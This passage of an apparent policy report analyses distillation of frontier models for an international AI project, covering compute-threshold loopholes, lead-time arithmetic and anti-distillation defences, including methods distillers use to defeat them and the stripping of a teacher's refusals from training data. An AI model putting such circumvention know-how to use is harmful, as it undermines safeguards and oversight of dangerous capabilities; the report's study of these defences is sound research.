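Anthropic's report on the campaigns doesn't name the student model or give the number of exchanges, the test scores, or the result for a similar student trained without Claude's answers. "Fewer" is also a loose limit, since the campaigns ranged from about 400,000 exchanges to 151 million. Muennighoff and colleagues' result with 1,000 examples makes the claim plausible, but outsiders can't tell whether the student came close to Claude or only improved a lot from a low starting point. According to Javaheri and colleagues, Anthropic's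 risk report of August 2026 also evaluated distillation, but without reinforcement learning afterwards, so it may understate what a capable developer would achieve.

Anthropic also found that distillation can make a student model better at dangerous biology or hacking even when the exchanges barely cover them. Its explanation is that general reasoning improves performance on nearly every task. Gudibande and colleagues had found in 2023 that students improved only on tasks that their training data covered well. Both findings could be true if reasoning transfers more widely than facts do. A student that learned to reason from mathematics and code would gain no new facts about viruses, but it might make better use of the biology already in its base model. The danger would then depend heavily on the base model, and Anthropic hasn't said which one it used.

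The two sources also differ on whether safe behaviour transfers. Gudibande and colleagues' student models became less toxic as they trained on more of ChatGPT's answers, because they learned to refuse as ChatGPT did. Anthropic says that Claude's safeguards do not transfer. A student model can learn refusals only from examples that contain them, and a developer that wants capability has little reason to keep those examples. Some of Claude's safeguards are separate programs that check requests, and training on Claude's answers wouldn't copy them.

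### What limits the transfer

The student's base model sets much of the limit. DeepSeek gave its students the same 800,000 examples, and their AIME scores ranged from 28.9% with 1.5 billion parameters to 72.6% with 32 billion. Size was only part of it, since a Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 70.0%, slightly below the Qwen model with fewer than half as many. Reinforcement learning depends on the base model too. DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, and it saw substantial gains only at 32 billion and above. (It later had some success with a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics.)

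A treaty that limited training runs would therefore limit what an outside developer could gain from distillation, if the developer had to train its own base model. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token. Alibaba reported training Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens, so the 32-billion-parameter version took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. MAGIC's threshold would forbid a run of that size, but MacAskill's would allow one nearly 300 times larger. Neither threshold would do much to restrict the use of strong base models that anyone can already download.

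Computing power is a limit mainly because of reinforcement learning. Training on the thousand traces took about 7 chip-hours. When DeepSeek trained a model by reinforcement learning alone, it ran 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, more than 5 million in total, and each attempt could run to tens of thousands of tokens. A teacher's answers can make more of the attempts succeed, but the developer still has to generate the attempts. Javaheri and colleagues, who work at universities, couldn't afford the computing power to run reinforcement learning on models above 3 billion parameters.

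More exchanges don't always make up for these limits. When Javaheri and colleagues collected three or eight answers to each question instead of one, their smallest student model did no better. Harder questions helped slightly. A developer that has already covered a skill may therefore gain more from new kinds of tasks than from more answers to the old ones.

Some of what makes a teacher model good never appears in its answers. A company that runs a popular service can see which answers users accept, correct or abandon, and can train on that feedback. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed companies will dominate open-weight models in one technical area, possibly through reinforcement learning on user feedback. A joint project with hundreds of millions of users in its member states could have a similar advantage, although that is an inference from how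 companies use feedback. A distiller would see the improved answers, but not the feedback that produced them. It also can't learn facts that nobody asks about, or how the teacher's developer plans to train the next model.

### Reading the gap between open and closed models

Several companies accused of distillation publish their models' weights, so the gap between open-weight and closed models offers some indication of what distillation achieves, though not a direct measure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months since January 2026. On its index, which combines many tests, the average gap was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Another Epoch AI estimate, which covers a different period, gives three months.

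Other estimates are longer. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 sets of tests and finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on public questions and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, or train on the questions by accident, so the private figure may be more accurate. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* says the gap has stayed between 6 and 18 months, and calls it remarkable that developers with much smaller budgets have kept it so stable.

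A short gap is compatible with almost any amount of distillation. In the earlier model of catching up, where the gap settles at $(1-g)/k$ months, a four-month gap fits both $g = 0.6$ (the developer's own monthly progress) with $k = 0.1$ (the effect of distillation) and $g = 0.92$ with $k = 0.02$. If distillation stopped, the first developer would fall behind by almost five more months each year and the second by only about one, even though their gaps are the same today.

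Open developers can also catch up by reading published research, hiring experienced staff, building on each other's models or doing good work of their own. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, calculates that open models first caught up with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. Meta is not among the companies accused in the recent campaigns. By the same measure, DeepSeek's V3 nearly matched GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o's release.

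The timing is also inconclusive. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, well before the largest distillation campaigns Anthropic has counted. So the growth in distillation didn't obviously bring open models closer. But the gap might have widened much more without it, especially for companies that couldn't buy enough chips.

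A joint project could learn more about leakage by comparing skills it offered to outsiders with similar skills it withheld. If outside developers caught up much faster on the skills it offered, its models' answers would be a likely cause. The comparison would be imperfect, because Anthropic's finding about dangerous capabilities suggests that answers about one skill can improve another.

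## What leakage would cost a joint project

How much a joint project would lose through leakage depends on its purpose. The published plans give it at least four purposes that distillation could undermine: holding a monopoly so that it has time to go slowly, guarding against misuse, earning income, and giving states a reason to join and obey the rules. Any estimate of the loss has to rely on assumed numbers or the experience of private companies.

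### A monopoly that provides time

Forethought wants an international project to have at least a short monopoly on AGI, and thinks that being able to pause for even a few months could be very valuable. One reason is that AI systems able to do research could work on safety themselves, so a month's delay should achieve more after they exist than before. Hausenloy and colleagues expect safer designs to be less capable or less attractive to customers, a "safety tax" that would make them lose to less safe ones in open competition.

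Both plans therefore depend on outsiders staying behind, and both rely on a compute threshold to keep them there. The threshold works only if a strong model requires a very large training run.

Suppose an outside developer collects 151 million exchanges, the number that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, and that they average 2,000 tokens (an assumption). That makes about 3 × 10¹¹ tokens. The student has 10¹¹ active parameters, which are the ones it uses for each token. With $N$ parameters, $D$ tokens and the usual six operations per parameter per token, the distillation costs

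$$6ND = 6 \times 10^{11} \times 3 \times 10^{11} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Pretraining the same student on 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens of ordinary text takes about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Reinforcement learning with five million attempts of 10,000 tokens each, roughly the scale of DeepSeek's published run, adds only about 4 × 10²² FLOP. The total is less than 1% of the Intelsat draft's threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP. If the exchanges were long coding sessions of 50,000 tokens each, the distillation would take 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still far below the threshold.

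MAGIC's lower threshold would forbid the pretraining but still allow distillation into an existing base model.

Whether the student would match the project's model depends on everything that limits transfer, but the threshold would not be an obstacle. The Intelsat draft's checks for the ability to automate AI research would not stop the student either, because they apply only to training runs above the threshold, and a student trained below it could learn some of that ability from the project's answers.

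### Should the teacher's computation count?

A compute threshold uses computation as a rough measure of capability. Part of a distilled student's capability comes from computation that someone else did, so it seems reasonable to count some of the teacher's computation too, though the total depends heavily on which part is counted.

*When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) counts two operations per teacher parameter for each token the teacher processes. If we also assume that the teacher in the example has 10¹² active parameters, producing the answers takes about 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

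| What the rule counts | Total for the example student |
|---|---|
| Distillation only | 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Distillation and the student's pretraining | 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| The same, plus producing the teacher's answers | 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| The same, plus training the teacher | Over 10²⁷ FLOP, if the teacher itself was over |

Counting the compute used to generate the teacher's answers would barely change a student's total, but counting the teacher's training compute would put every student of a model above the threshold over it too, including a small medical model that a hospital distilled with permission. The threshold would in effect become a licensing rule for distillation. It would also be hard to enforce, because inspectors who monitor a developer's chips would see only the student's training.

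Busbridge and colleagues calculate the most efficient use of computing power both with and without the teacher's training, because the answer differs when the teacher already exists. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) divides the energy used to produce a teacher's outputs among all the students that train on them, so each student's share shrinks as developers reuse the data. That makes sense for measuring energy use, but a safety rule that used the same method would reward developers for sharing the same leaked outputs.

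Some rules already count the computation used to produce synthetic data, meaning training data that a model produced. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities, which brings extra duties. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), a developer that trains on non-public synthetic data must include the computation that produced it in the training total. This covers discarded data, so a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 has to count all 100. The developer doesn't have to count the training of a parent model used in distillation, or the production of publicly accessible synthetic data.

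Under these rules, the example student's total is 9.8 × 10²⁴, just under the EU's threshold. The guidelines accept estimates within 30% of the true figure, so an honest developer could report a number above or below it. An outside developer would also have to guess the teacher's size. A joint project would know the size and could calculate the figure, but only for customers it had correctly identified.

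New York's RAISE Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and models distilled from them if the computing for the distillation costs over $5 million, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). California's similar law has no distillation clause (DLA Piper, 2025). The distillation in the example would cost about $250,000 on chips that sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and rent for an assumed $2 an hour. Even if buying the answers counted, 3 × 10¹¹ tokens at $15 per million would add at most $4.5 million, leaving the total just under the $5 million threshold. The Act also defines distillation as supervised learning, which may leave out a developer that uses the teacher only to grade its student's attempts.

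### Thresholds without distillation

The 10²⁷ threshold may be too high even if nobody distils anything. Kaplan (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026) states that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10²⁶ operations. The LessWrong user backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026) notes that this count includes reinforcement learning, and calls it really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying computing power.

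In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, may be among the exceptions. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and methods have since become three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10²⁶ operations to match it. Verification could then still work if the dangerous capabilities begin at about that level. These are an outsider's guesses. But a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations would also have needed no approval under the Intelsat draft.

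The project could lower the threshold over time, as both plans allow, but a lower threshold would cover more developers who pose little danger. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports this objection to a threshold proposed for American law.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) suggests investigating models that perform unusually well for the computation their developers declare. A model distilled from another might stand out in this way, but so would an honest developer's model built with better methods.

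Kaplan also discusses a different kind of limit that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed. Companies would agree not to train models below a certain pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any later training, until they could monitor such models well enough. The limit would not cover reinforcement learning, which does not affect pretraining loss. It would probably also miss most distillation, because developers usually train on a teacher's answers after pretraining.

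### How long the lead would last

Suppose outsiders working alone would need $L$ months to match the project's new model. The project keeps the model to itself for $d$ months and then opens it to users, after which an outside developer needs $c$ months to match it by distillation. The project's lead is then

$$\text{lead} = \min(L,\; d + c)$$

With invented values of $L = 12$, $d = 3$ and $c = 4$, the lead is 7 months, which is 5 months shorter than it would be without leakage. If controls on distillation raise $c$ to 8, the lead grows to 11 months. Against a stronger developer with $L = 6$, the lead is 6 months with or without leakage, so the controls would not lengthen it.

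A compute threshold can lengthen $L$, since outsiders would have to find a way to build the model with less computation. But it does little to lengthen $c$, because distillation needs so little computation. If a threshold raised $L$ from 12 months to 24, the lead in the example would still be 7 months. To get the full benefit of the threshold, the project would have to make distillation slower or release its models later, and a later release also makes its members wait.

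How much a threshold adds to $L$ depends on how fast training becomes more efficient. If the project used 10²⁸ operations, outsiders limited to 10²⁷ would need a tenfold gain in efficiency to match it. This would take about 25 months if efficiency tripled each year, about 10 months if it rose 16-fold, and about 7 months if it rose 60-fold. The LessWrong post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues for the 60-fold rate. A reader there thinks 3 is too low. The reader finds 16 to 26 reasonable for the yearly fall in the cost of reaching a given benchmark score, but too high as a measure of better methods alone. Estimates based on benchmark scores may already include gains from distillation, so using them for $L$ could count the same leakage twice.

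The formula assumes that distillation alone can produce an equal model, which may be false for the hardest skills. It also assumes that the project releases its full model and that outsiders have learned nothing from earlier ones. It treats an outsider's own research and distillation as separate routes, although a developer would use both. If progress from the two adds up, the outsider covers a quarter of the distance in the first 3 months. It then advances by $1/12 + 1/4 = 1/3$ of the distance each month and finishes in another 2.25 months, which cuts the lead from 7 months to 5.25.

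### Safeguards that stay behind

A student model picks up its teacher's refusals only from examples that contain them, and a developer can easily find and delete most of these by searching for common phrases. The student's response to a dangerous request then depends on its base model and any later training. The developer may well add its own safeguards, particularly if it sells to businesses, but the project can't make it do so. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can train the refusals away.

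The project would also no longer be able to see how people use the capability. Anthropic describes banning a group that used Claude to build and run hacking tools and whose methods matched those of Russian state espionage. In another case, Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science but some with possible military uses. If those users had run a distilled model on their own computers, Anthropic could not have banned them or reviewed their activity.

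Closing accounts matters because filters can't block all dangerous work. In two of Anthropic's cases, researchers worked on toxins that could lead either to medicines or to weapons, and its biology filter let most of the work through by design. Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users. But its experiments suggest that a student model can sometimes acquire such abilities from exchanges on other subjects, and leakage of this kind would undermine those programmes.

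However, the comparison should be with the safeguards a project would actually have. Both toxin researchers were using Claude from places where Anthropic doesn't offer it, until Anthropic closed their accounts in May. Leakage also adds little danger if a freely available model can already do the same thing. It would do the most damage when the project's model had an ability that no outside model had, which is also when distillers would have the strongest reason to copy it.

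### Revenue

A project that sells access has to recover the cost of developing its models, while a distiller pays only for the answers and its own training. In the example, the answers cost at most $4.5 million, a tiny amount compared with the €30–35 billion that the proposed CERN for AI would spend in its first three years.

A distiller can charge less than the project because it has a smaller investment to recover. Suppose each model costs $2 per million tokens to run, and the project must charge another $3 to recover its investment while the distiller must charge only another 50 cents. The distiller can then sell for $2.50 what the project must sell for $5, and customers who don't need the newest model may switch. Real distillers also pay for staff, chips and reinforcement learning, so the gap would usually be narrower.

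The loss would matter more to some projects than to others. Under Forethought's draft, investors expect a share of the profits, so leakage would reduce their return and perhaps their willingness to fund the next model. Hausenloy and colleagues imagine MAGIC giving its scientific results to members at little or no cost, so it would have little early revenue to lose. Member governments might also accept some lost income because lower prices would help their hospitals and companies. The more serious danger is that a project short of money would spend less on safety work that its customers don't notice.

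### Reasons to join and obey

Leakage could let a state enjoy some of the project's benefits without accepting its rules. Suppose the benefits are worth $B$ to a state, obeying the rules costs it $C$, and it could obtain a fraction $s$ of the benefits through leakage anyway. It gains from obeying only if

$$B - C > sB$$

With $B = 10$ and $C = 4$, obeying is worthwhile as long as less than 60% of the benefits leak.

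Many of the benefits in the Intelsat draft, including votes, advanced chips and promises to respect other countries' sovereignty, can't leak through a model's answers. $s$ stays low for a state that values these benefits highly, but a state that mainly wants strong models could find leakage a good substitute.

Small non-member states might be in the second position. The draft reserves 5% of equity to be split equally among countries in good standing and another 5% to be split by population. If 150 countries qualified, each would get about 0.03% from the equal split, or $33 million a year on a hypothetical annual profit of $100 billion. A cheap model distilled from the project's could easily be worth more than that to a country's economy.

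Leakage also weakens the threat of punishment. A country that loses its good standing loses access to the project's models, but this matters less if its developers already have a good student model. The student would become outdated, though, so losing access would still be a partial deterrent while the project is improving its models quickly.

MAGIC would be more vulnerable to leakage because its ban on other advanced AI development has to hold almost everywhere. If a few states built strong general models from leaked capability and suffered no penalty, others would have less reason to keep obeying the ban. Hausenloy and colleagues expect states to join partly for global safety, and that motive would also weaken once the ban had visibly failed.

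On the other hand, leakage could make theft of the project's weights less likely. A state that can get a fairly good model by distillation may see less reason to risk stealing the weights, so a project that stopped all leakage might face more attempts at theft.

### The case for some leakage

The argument so far depends on the assumption that the project deserves its lead. Someone who fears it might abuse its power could welcome some leakage, because outsiders with capable models would depend less on the project. They could keep their hospitals and companies running if the project cut them off, and they would have more bargaining power.

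This is a reasonable worry about the published plans. Forethought lists concentration of power among its main reservations about an international project, and its draft would let the United States make all but the major decisions alone. Under the draft, the project would promise not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty, but a country without capable AI might find it hard to enforce that promise. Hausenloy and colleagues also concede that a greater variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than a monopoly would.

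Leakage is a bad way to distribute power because the capability goes to whoever can distil best, which is more likely to be a large company or a well-funded military than a poor country with few chips. Forethought's plan has more direct protections, such as spreading the project's data centres across member countries and giving the leaders of every founding member access to switches that shut the centres down. Allowing chosen countries to distil the models could also give them some independence without letting everyone else take the same capability.

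Those protections depend on the members that hold them. Non-members would have no switch, so an outside model might be their only protection, even if it was months behind. Their interest in having that model therefore conflicts with the project's need for time. In the example, stopping leakage would extend the lead from 7 months to 12. The extra 5 months would give a careful project more time for safety work, but would also give an abusive one more time without a rival.

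## Changing or hiding answers to prevent distillation

Distillation trains a student model on another model's answers, so a joint project could try to slow it by changing its model's answers. The project could leave out the most instructive parts or choose wording that is harder to learn from. It could also mark the text, which would not prevent distillation but might reveal it later. Honest users get their answers from the same model, so these defences usually make the answers worse for them too. A defence is worth having only if it harms distillers much more than honest users.

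### Withholding probabilities and reasoning

The simplest step is to return text without token probabilities, though distillers can still train on the text. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon et al.) notes that many providers once offered token probabilities but have since restricted them because of the risk of extraction. Without them, honest users lose a rough measure of the model's confidence, which software can use to pass doubtful cases to a person.

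When providers return summaries instead of reasoning traces, users cannot check the full working, though the summaries reportedly stop models from revealing memorised passwords. Summaries look weak as a defence against distillation, because Javaheri and colleagues found that small student models gained about as much from summarised reasoning as from full traces once they had also gone through reinforcement learning.

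A provider could go further and remove the reasoning altogether. Jiang tested this and three other defences in DistillGuard. The teacher, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, answered 10,000 prompts: 3,000 in mathematics, 3,000 in coding and 4,000 open-ended. Jiang applied one defence at a time to these same answers and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student on each version, testing nine settings in all. The table shows the strongest setting of each defence, and its last column gives the relative fall in the teacher's mathematics score.

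| Defence | Student, mathematics | Student, coding | Student, conversation (out of 10) | Teacher's loss in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | None |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 8% |
| Wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 24% |
| Answers cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 13% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 84% |

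Removing the reasoning was the only change that did much to prevent distillation, and only in mathematics. Jiang suggests that code is hard to protect because a program itself contains the logic of the solution. This is a serious gap, since coding was a main target of several of the campaigns Anthropic reported.

Removing the reasoning also seemed to make the teacher much worse at mathematics, as its score fell from 78.4% to 12.6%. This drop is odd if the software deleted the working after the teacher had finished, because correct final answers should have stayed correct. Perhaps the software often deleted the answer as well, or left it in a form that the marking program couldn't read. In that case the student trained on damaged answers too, and a more careful version of the defence might harm users less but also be less effective at preventing distillation.

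Wrong answers hurt honest users more than distillers. A distiller can run a program against tests and throw away the failures, but someone who asks a question because they don't know the answer has no such check.

Jiang's distiller asked each question once and trained on whatever answer it got, so a more careful distiller would probably lose even less. But a student from a different model family than the teacher's might be easier to disrupt.

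### Choosing words that teach badly

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, proposed a subtler change. A language model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities. Their method adds an estimate of how much each possible token would harm a student that trained on it. The teacher picks token $v$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{Z}\exp\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\log p_T(v \mid x_{1:t}) + \lambda\,\hat\Delta(v \mid x_{1:t})\right)$$

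Here $x_{1:t}$ is the text so far, $p_T$ is the teacher's usual probability and $\tau$ is the temperature. $\hat\Delta$ is the estimated harm, $\lambda$ is its weight, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. When $\lambda$ is zero, the teacher writes as normal.

The provider doesn't know what student the distiller will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in. In principle it could train the stand-in on each candidate token and measure how much worse it became at, say, mathematics. With tens of thousands of candidates at every position, this would take far too long. But for a small training step, the increase in the stand-in's loss $\ell$ on mathematics is proportional to

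$$\nabla \ell(\theta_P) \cdot \nabla \log p_P(v \mid x_{1:t})$$

where $\theta_P$ stands for the stand-in's weights and $p_P$ for its probabilities. The gradient on the left is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make the stand-in worse at mathematics. The gradient on the right is the direction in which training on $v$ would move them. If the two directions agree, training on $v$ does harm.

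The same product also measures how much more likely $v$ becomes when the weights move in the harmful direction, and this is much easier to calculate. The provider computes $g = \nabla \ell(\theta_P)$ once and makes a second copy of the stand-in with its weights moved a small distance $\epsilon$ along $g$. At each position it compares the two copies:

$$\hat\Delta(v \mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{\log p(v \mid x_{1:t};\, \theta_P + \epsilon g) - \log p(v \mid x_{1:t};\, \theta_P)}{\epsilon}$$

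If the damaged copy gives a token a higher probability than the original does, training on that token would push a student towards the damaged state. Running each copy once gives this estimate for every candidate token, so the method adds two runs of a small model for each token the teacher generates.

As an invented example, suppose that in the earlier question about the divisors of 72, the teacher gives a probability of 0.90 to "4", 0.09 to "12" (right, but without the working) and 0.01 to the mistaken "3". Their harm estimates are 0, 1 and 2 respectively, and the temperature is 1. With $\lambda = 1$, the chance of "12" rises from 9% to 20% and the chance of "3" from 1% to 6%. With $\lambda = 2$, they rise to 32% and 26%. A small $\lambda$ mostly deprives the student of some useful working, but a large one gives the user wrong answers.

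Savani and colleagues tested the method on mathematics with a 7-billion-parameter teacher, a Qwen stand-in and a Llama student, the last two being from different model families. As they raised $\lambda$, the teacher's and student's scores both fell, but the student's fell faster. The teacher could still score 70% while producing answers that left the student worse than before distillation. Raising the temperature instead, which makes answers more random, did the same damage to the student only when the teacher's score had dropped to 20%.

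However, accuracy understates how much changing the answers harms users. One of the published answers at about the 70% setting starts with stray words such as "fiber" and an apology that the model isn't designed for sales calculations, then solves the problem correctly. An automatic grader would mark this correct, but a paying customer might still be unhappy with it. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* makes the same objection and argues that tests should also measure how fluent and usable the answers are.

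Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, ran antidistillation sampling on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. About 10% of the answers got stuck in repetition, and 19% never reached a final answer. The model also wrote about a third more slowly. Ngo and Chattopadhyay propose a rival method, so they had a reason to look for faults, but similar nonsense appears in the original examples. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) alters only a few influential parts of each trace, to make the changes less noticeable.

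### Retries and further training

Savani and colleagues assumed that the distiller asks each question once and trains on the raw answers. Libon and colleagues used the same models and 5,231 questions but gave the distiller more freedom. They looked at five values of $\lambda$ that kept the teacher at least 70% accurate. At all five, deleting repetitive passages before training was enough to raise the student above its original score.

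They then let the distiller retry questions it had got wrong answers to. With about 10,500 requests, twice the number of questions, students at the three mildest settings did almost as well as students of an unaltered teacher. One extra input feature, which some providers offer and others have withdrawn, weakened the defence further.

Honest users also retry. If an altered model answers a question correctly with probability $a$, a user needs $1/a$ attempts on average to get a correct answer, which is 1.25 attempts at 80% accuracy and 2 at 50%. Libon and colleagues argue that a test should allow the distiller at least as many requests as an honest user would need. With this allowance, students also recovered almost completely at the stronger settings. Stronger alteration may therefore be partly self-defeating, because it makes honest users send more requests, which lets a distiller send more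 without standing out.

Retrying in this way only works if the distiller can recognise a wrong answer. That is easy in school mathematics and much harder for a legal argument, so these results may overstate how well a distiller would recover on open-ended tasks. Even so, Libon and colleagues warn that policymakers could mistake success in one narrow test for real protection. A treaty that required a joint project to use "anti-distillation measures" without specifying what kind of distiller they had to withstand would make the same mistake more likely.

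Javaheri and colleagues gave the distiller a different advantage by adding reinforcement learning to the student's training after distillation. They tested three strengths of antidistillation sampling, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen teacher and a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen student. The student's scores are averages over three mathematics tests.

| Strength of alteration | Teacher's relative loss | Student after distillation | Student after reinforcement learning too |
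|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 38.0% | 40.6% |
| Low | 10% | 34.9% | 40.8% |
| Mild | 30% | 30.7% | 41.3% |
| High | 86% | 13.1% | 34.3% |
| No distillation | Not applicable | 24.3% (untrained) | 40.3% |

Reinforcement learning closed the gap except at the high setting, where the teacher was nearly useless to everyone.

This result is less impressive than it looks. The bottom row shows that distillation added almost nothing to reinforcement learning, as in the earlier comparison of Qwen models, so the defence had very little benefit to remove. Javaheri and colleagues also ran the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter Llama student and a larger teacher. Distillation on unaltered answers raised that student's final score from 24.3% without a teacher to 27.9%. Students trained on altered answers scored 22.3% (low) and 21.4% (mild), which is worse than training without a teacher.

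Javaheri and colleagues suggest that these students may just have had a worse teacher, but the effect for a distiller is the same. So the defence failed when distillation helped the student little and worked when it helped more. Both students were tiny by commercial standards, and it's hard to say which better represents a frontier developer's model. The defence still made answers less accurate for users in the Llama experiment, where the student did not get noticeably worse until the teacher had lost at least 10% of its accuracy.

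### Altering answers only for suspects

A provider could alter answers only for accounts it suspects of distillation, leaving most users unaffected. According to Libon and colleagues, leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, showed that Anthropic's API could silently add invented tool descriptions to the model's instructions. A student model trained on such a session might learn to call tools that don't exist.

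Ngo and Chattopadhyay change the style of the answers instead. They had the Gemma teacher solve 200 problems normally and again in four awkward styles: informal notes, an irrelevant digression, a wrong start that the model later corrects, and dense jargon. For each style, they averaged the difference between the model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) in that style and in its normal answers. Adding this average difference to the activations while the model writes pushes it into that style. Because the style doesn't come from a written instruction, the user can't easily cancel it with another instruction. The provider switches styles from request to request so that the distiller can't look for one pattern.

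The students' mathematics scores fell by roughly 6 to 12%, while the teacher's barely changed. The digressions alone cut one student's score by up to 32%. The method had much less effect on multiple-choice questions, and it hardly slowed the model's writing.

It also depends on a detector, which Ngo and Chattopadhyay assume exists but do not build. When they altered half of the training answers, student models did about as well as when none were altered. The damage became clear at 75%, so a distiller that kept half its accounts from being flagged could lose very little. Having a capable model rewrite the answers in plain language also removed the protection, at some extra cost to the distiller.

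The argument for secretly altering answers instead of banning the account is that a banned distiller knows at once to open new accounts. A distiller who doesn't notice the changes keeps paying for poor training data and may only discover the problem after training. But a wrongly suspected customer wouldn't notice either, and Ngo and Chattopadhyay did not study what happens to such customers.

### Making separate accounts repeat each other

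In *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) describe a method that doesn't require the provider to alter the wording of answers or to suspect particular accounts. A model's answer depends on the question and on random numbers used to choose among likely tokens. Normally, every request gets fresh random numbers. With this method, the provider sorts questions by subject and picks the random numbers based on the subject and how many questions the account has already asked about it.

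An account's first and second questions about divisors get unrelated random numbers, so a user with one account sees the same range of answers as before. But every account's first question about divisors gets the same random numbers. A distiller that spreads similar questions over 50 accounts therefore collects many near-copies of the same answers.

In the simplest case, $K$ accounts that make $T$ requests each yield only $T$ different answers instead of $KT$. The error from having too little data typically shrinks with the square root of the number of independent examples, so with 50 accounts the bound on that error would be about $\sqrt{50} \approx 7$ times larger than without the defence. If the questions cover $N$ subjects, the effective number of examples is closer to $NT$, so the protection weakens as $N$ approaches $K$.

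Diao and colleagues tested this with a 397-billion-parameter Qwen teacher, which also wrote nine rephrasings of every question. They had similar questions share random numbers only 70% of the time, to imitate a provider that sorts questions imperfectly.

| Test and student | Before distillation | Normal answers | Shared random numbers | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics), Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% | 36% |
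| GSM8K, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% | 26% |
| MATH (competition problems), Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% | 39% |
| MATH, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% | 19% |
| HumanEval (coding), Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% | 44% |

The students still gained a lot, but this is a useful reduction for a defence that leaves each account's answers statistically unchanged. The defence also worked on code, which Jiang's defences did not protect. The test favoured the defence because every question came in ten versions, and a distiller with more varied questions would lose less. But some real campaigns have similarly sent many variations of the same prompt through hundreds of accounts. A distiller that worked out how the provider sorts questions could send similar ones through a single account, although that account would then be busier and easier to spot. Diao and colleagues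 did not train the students further with reinforcement learning.

The method disadvantages honest organisations that ask similar questions from many accounts, such as large academic projects that evaluate models. They would receive less varied answers than they expected, so Diao and colleagues recommend giving them a separate, approved form of access.

### Marks that a student inherits

A provider can also hide a statistical mark, or watermark, in its answers. In a common method, a secret key and the last few tokens determine a "green list" of, for example, half the vocabulary, and the model slightly favours tokens on that list. A reader sees nothing unusual, but someone with the key can count the green tokens and find more than would be expected by chance.

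A student that trains on marked text inherits a weaker form of the preference. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, strengthen this effect with a stand-in student. The older method raises the score of every green token by the same amount. Theirs changes the score of token $v$ in proportion to

$$q_v\,(\mathbb{1}[v \in S] - L)$$

where $q_v$ is the stand-in's probability for the token, $S$ is the green list, $L$ is the total probability of green tokens, and $\mathbb{1}[v \in S]$ is 1 for a green token and 0 otherwise. If $L$ is 0.5, a green token with a probability of 0.4 gets a push of 0.2, while one with a probability of 0.01 gets only 0.005. The method saves its pushes for tokens that a student is likely to pick up.

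To test a suspected student, the provider has it continue $n$ different texts and measures the share $g$ of green tokens. If the green list covers a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary, the chance that an unrelated model would score at least as high is no more than

$$p = e^{-2n(g-\gamma)^2}$$

With $\gamma = 0.5$ and $g = 0.52$, 1,000 texts give $p \approx 0.45$, which is no evidence, while 10,000 texts give $p \approx 0.0003$. The provider can run this test through a rival's API without seeing the rival's weights, but could not run it on a model that a military never lets outsiders use.

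The mark lowers answer quality somewhat, because it changes which tokens the model picks. At the same teacher accuracy on GSM8K, Xu and colleagues got a $p$ of 0.01, compared with 0.09 for the older method. A $p$ of 0.01 is still weak evidence if the provider tests many models, since testing 50 innocent ones could produce at least one false match about 40% of the time. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) reports earlier results with $p$ below 10⁻³⁰, which shows that much stronger evidence is possible in some conditions.

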